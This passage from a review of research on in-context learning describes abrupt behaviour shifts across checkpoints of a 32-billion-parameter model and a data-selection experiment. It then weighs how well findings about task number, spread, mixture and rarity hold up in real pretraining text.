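The 32-billion-parameter model's preference changed abruptly during training. It answered 81% of the queries correctly after 2.17 trillion tokens (word fragments), none after 2.19 trillion, and 81.7% after 2.21 trillion. Similar jumps occurred in tests with reversed labels, where "positive" means negative, and in tests with common misconceptions. Meanwhile, accuracy on ordinary benchmarks remained stable.

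The training text was in random order, so its distribution hardly changed between those checkpoints, and a fixed prior learned from it can't explain the jumps. The jumps also differ from the fading seen in synthetic experiments, where a general rule usually appeared once and was then lost. Wen and colleagues suggest that general and shallow rules compete for the network's limited capacity, and that the most recent training data can determine which one the model follows. Single training steps barely changed the behaviour, and averaging five checkpoints reduced the jumps without removing them, so ordinary training noise is an unlikely cause. Larger models followed the general rule more often, as expected if capacity is limited, but this is only indirect evidence of competition.

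To test the role of the data, Wen and colleagues continued training an intermediate checkpoint of the 32-billion-parameter model on three different selections from its original training data:

- text chosen at random
- text that had encouraged continuing the pattern in the original run
- text that had encouraged doing the arithmetic in the original run

With randomly selected text, the model kept switching between the two behaviours. With each of the other selections, it settled on the intended one. The architecture and starting weights were the same each time, so this is good evidence that the choice of ordinary training text can change which rule a large language model applies to a prompt.

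Wen and colleagues describe the experiment as small-scale and preliminary. It also used the same counting test to choose the data and to judge the result, so the selected text may have encouraged arithmetic in general or only better answers to this kind of prompt.

Their other results make the narrower reading plausible. Checkpoints' scores on two sets of film reviews with reversed labels had a correlation of only 0.43, and the correlation between scores on reviews and topic classification was close to zero. A checkpoint that follows the general rule in one test may therefore follow the shallow one in another. They also chose the text by its effect rather than by a property such as the number or variety of its tasks, so the experiment doesn't show what made it effective.

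### Which synthetic findings have a test in language

The four main findings about the task distribution differ in how much support they have from text:

- *Number of tasks.* There is no direct test in ordinary pretraining text, since it would require a count. Min, Lewis and colleagues (2021) provided an indirect one in *MetaICL*, where each labelled dataset counted as a task. They fine-tuned a language model on prompts built from many such datasets, drawn from a pool of 142, and found that a varied set was key to learning new tasks in context.
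- *Spread.* A direct test would need a measure of the distance between tasks in text, and no agreed measure exists. Shin and colleagues' comparison of corpora is indirect, because the number of tasks and much else changed along with the range of sources.
- *Mixture.* Here the evidence is best. The API-calling and translation experiments tested mixtures directly, but in fine-tuning, and most of the benefit was there without any examples in the prompt. For pretraining, the tests are indirect: Shin and colleagues combined sources and Wen and colleagues selected text, but neither group controlled the proportions of known kinds of task.
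- *Rarity.* The tests are indirect because they concern words and numbers rather than tasks. Besides the rare words in Han and colleagues' passages, Razeghi, Logan and colleagues (2022), in *Impact of Pretraining Term Frequencies on Few-Shot Reasoning*, found that language models did arithmetic from examples more accurately with numbers that were common in their training text. In some cases, the difference between the most and least common tenth was more than 70 percentage points. This is what one would expect if models learn little from rare cases, but the researchers observed the frequencies and didn't change them.
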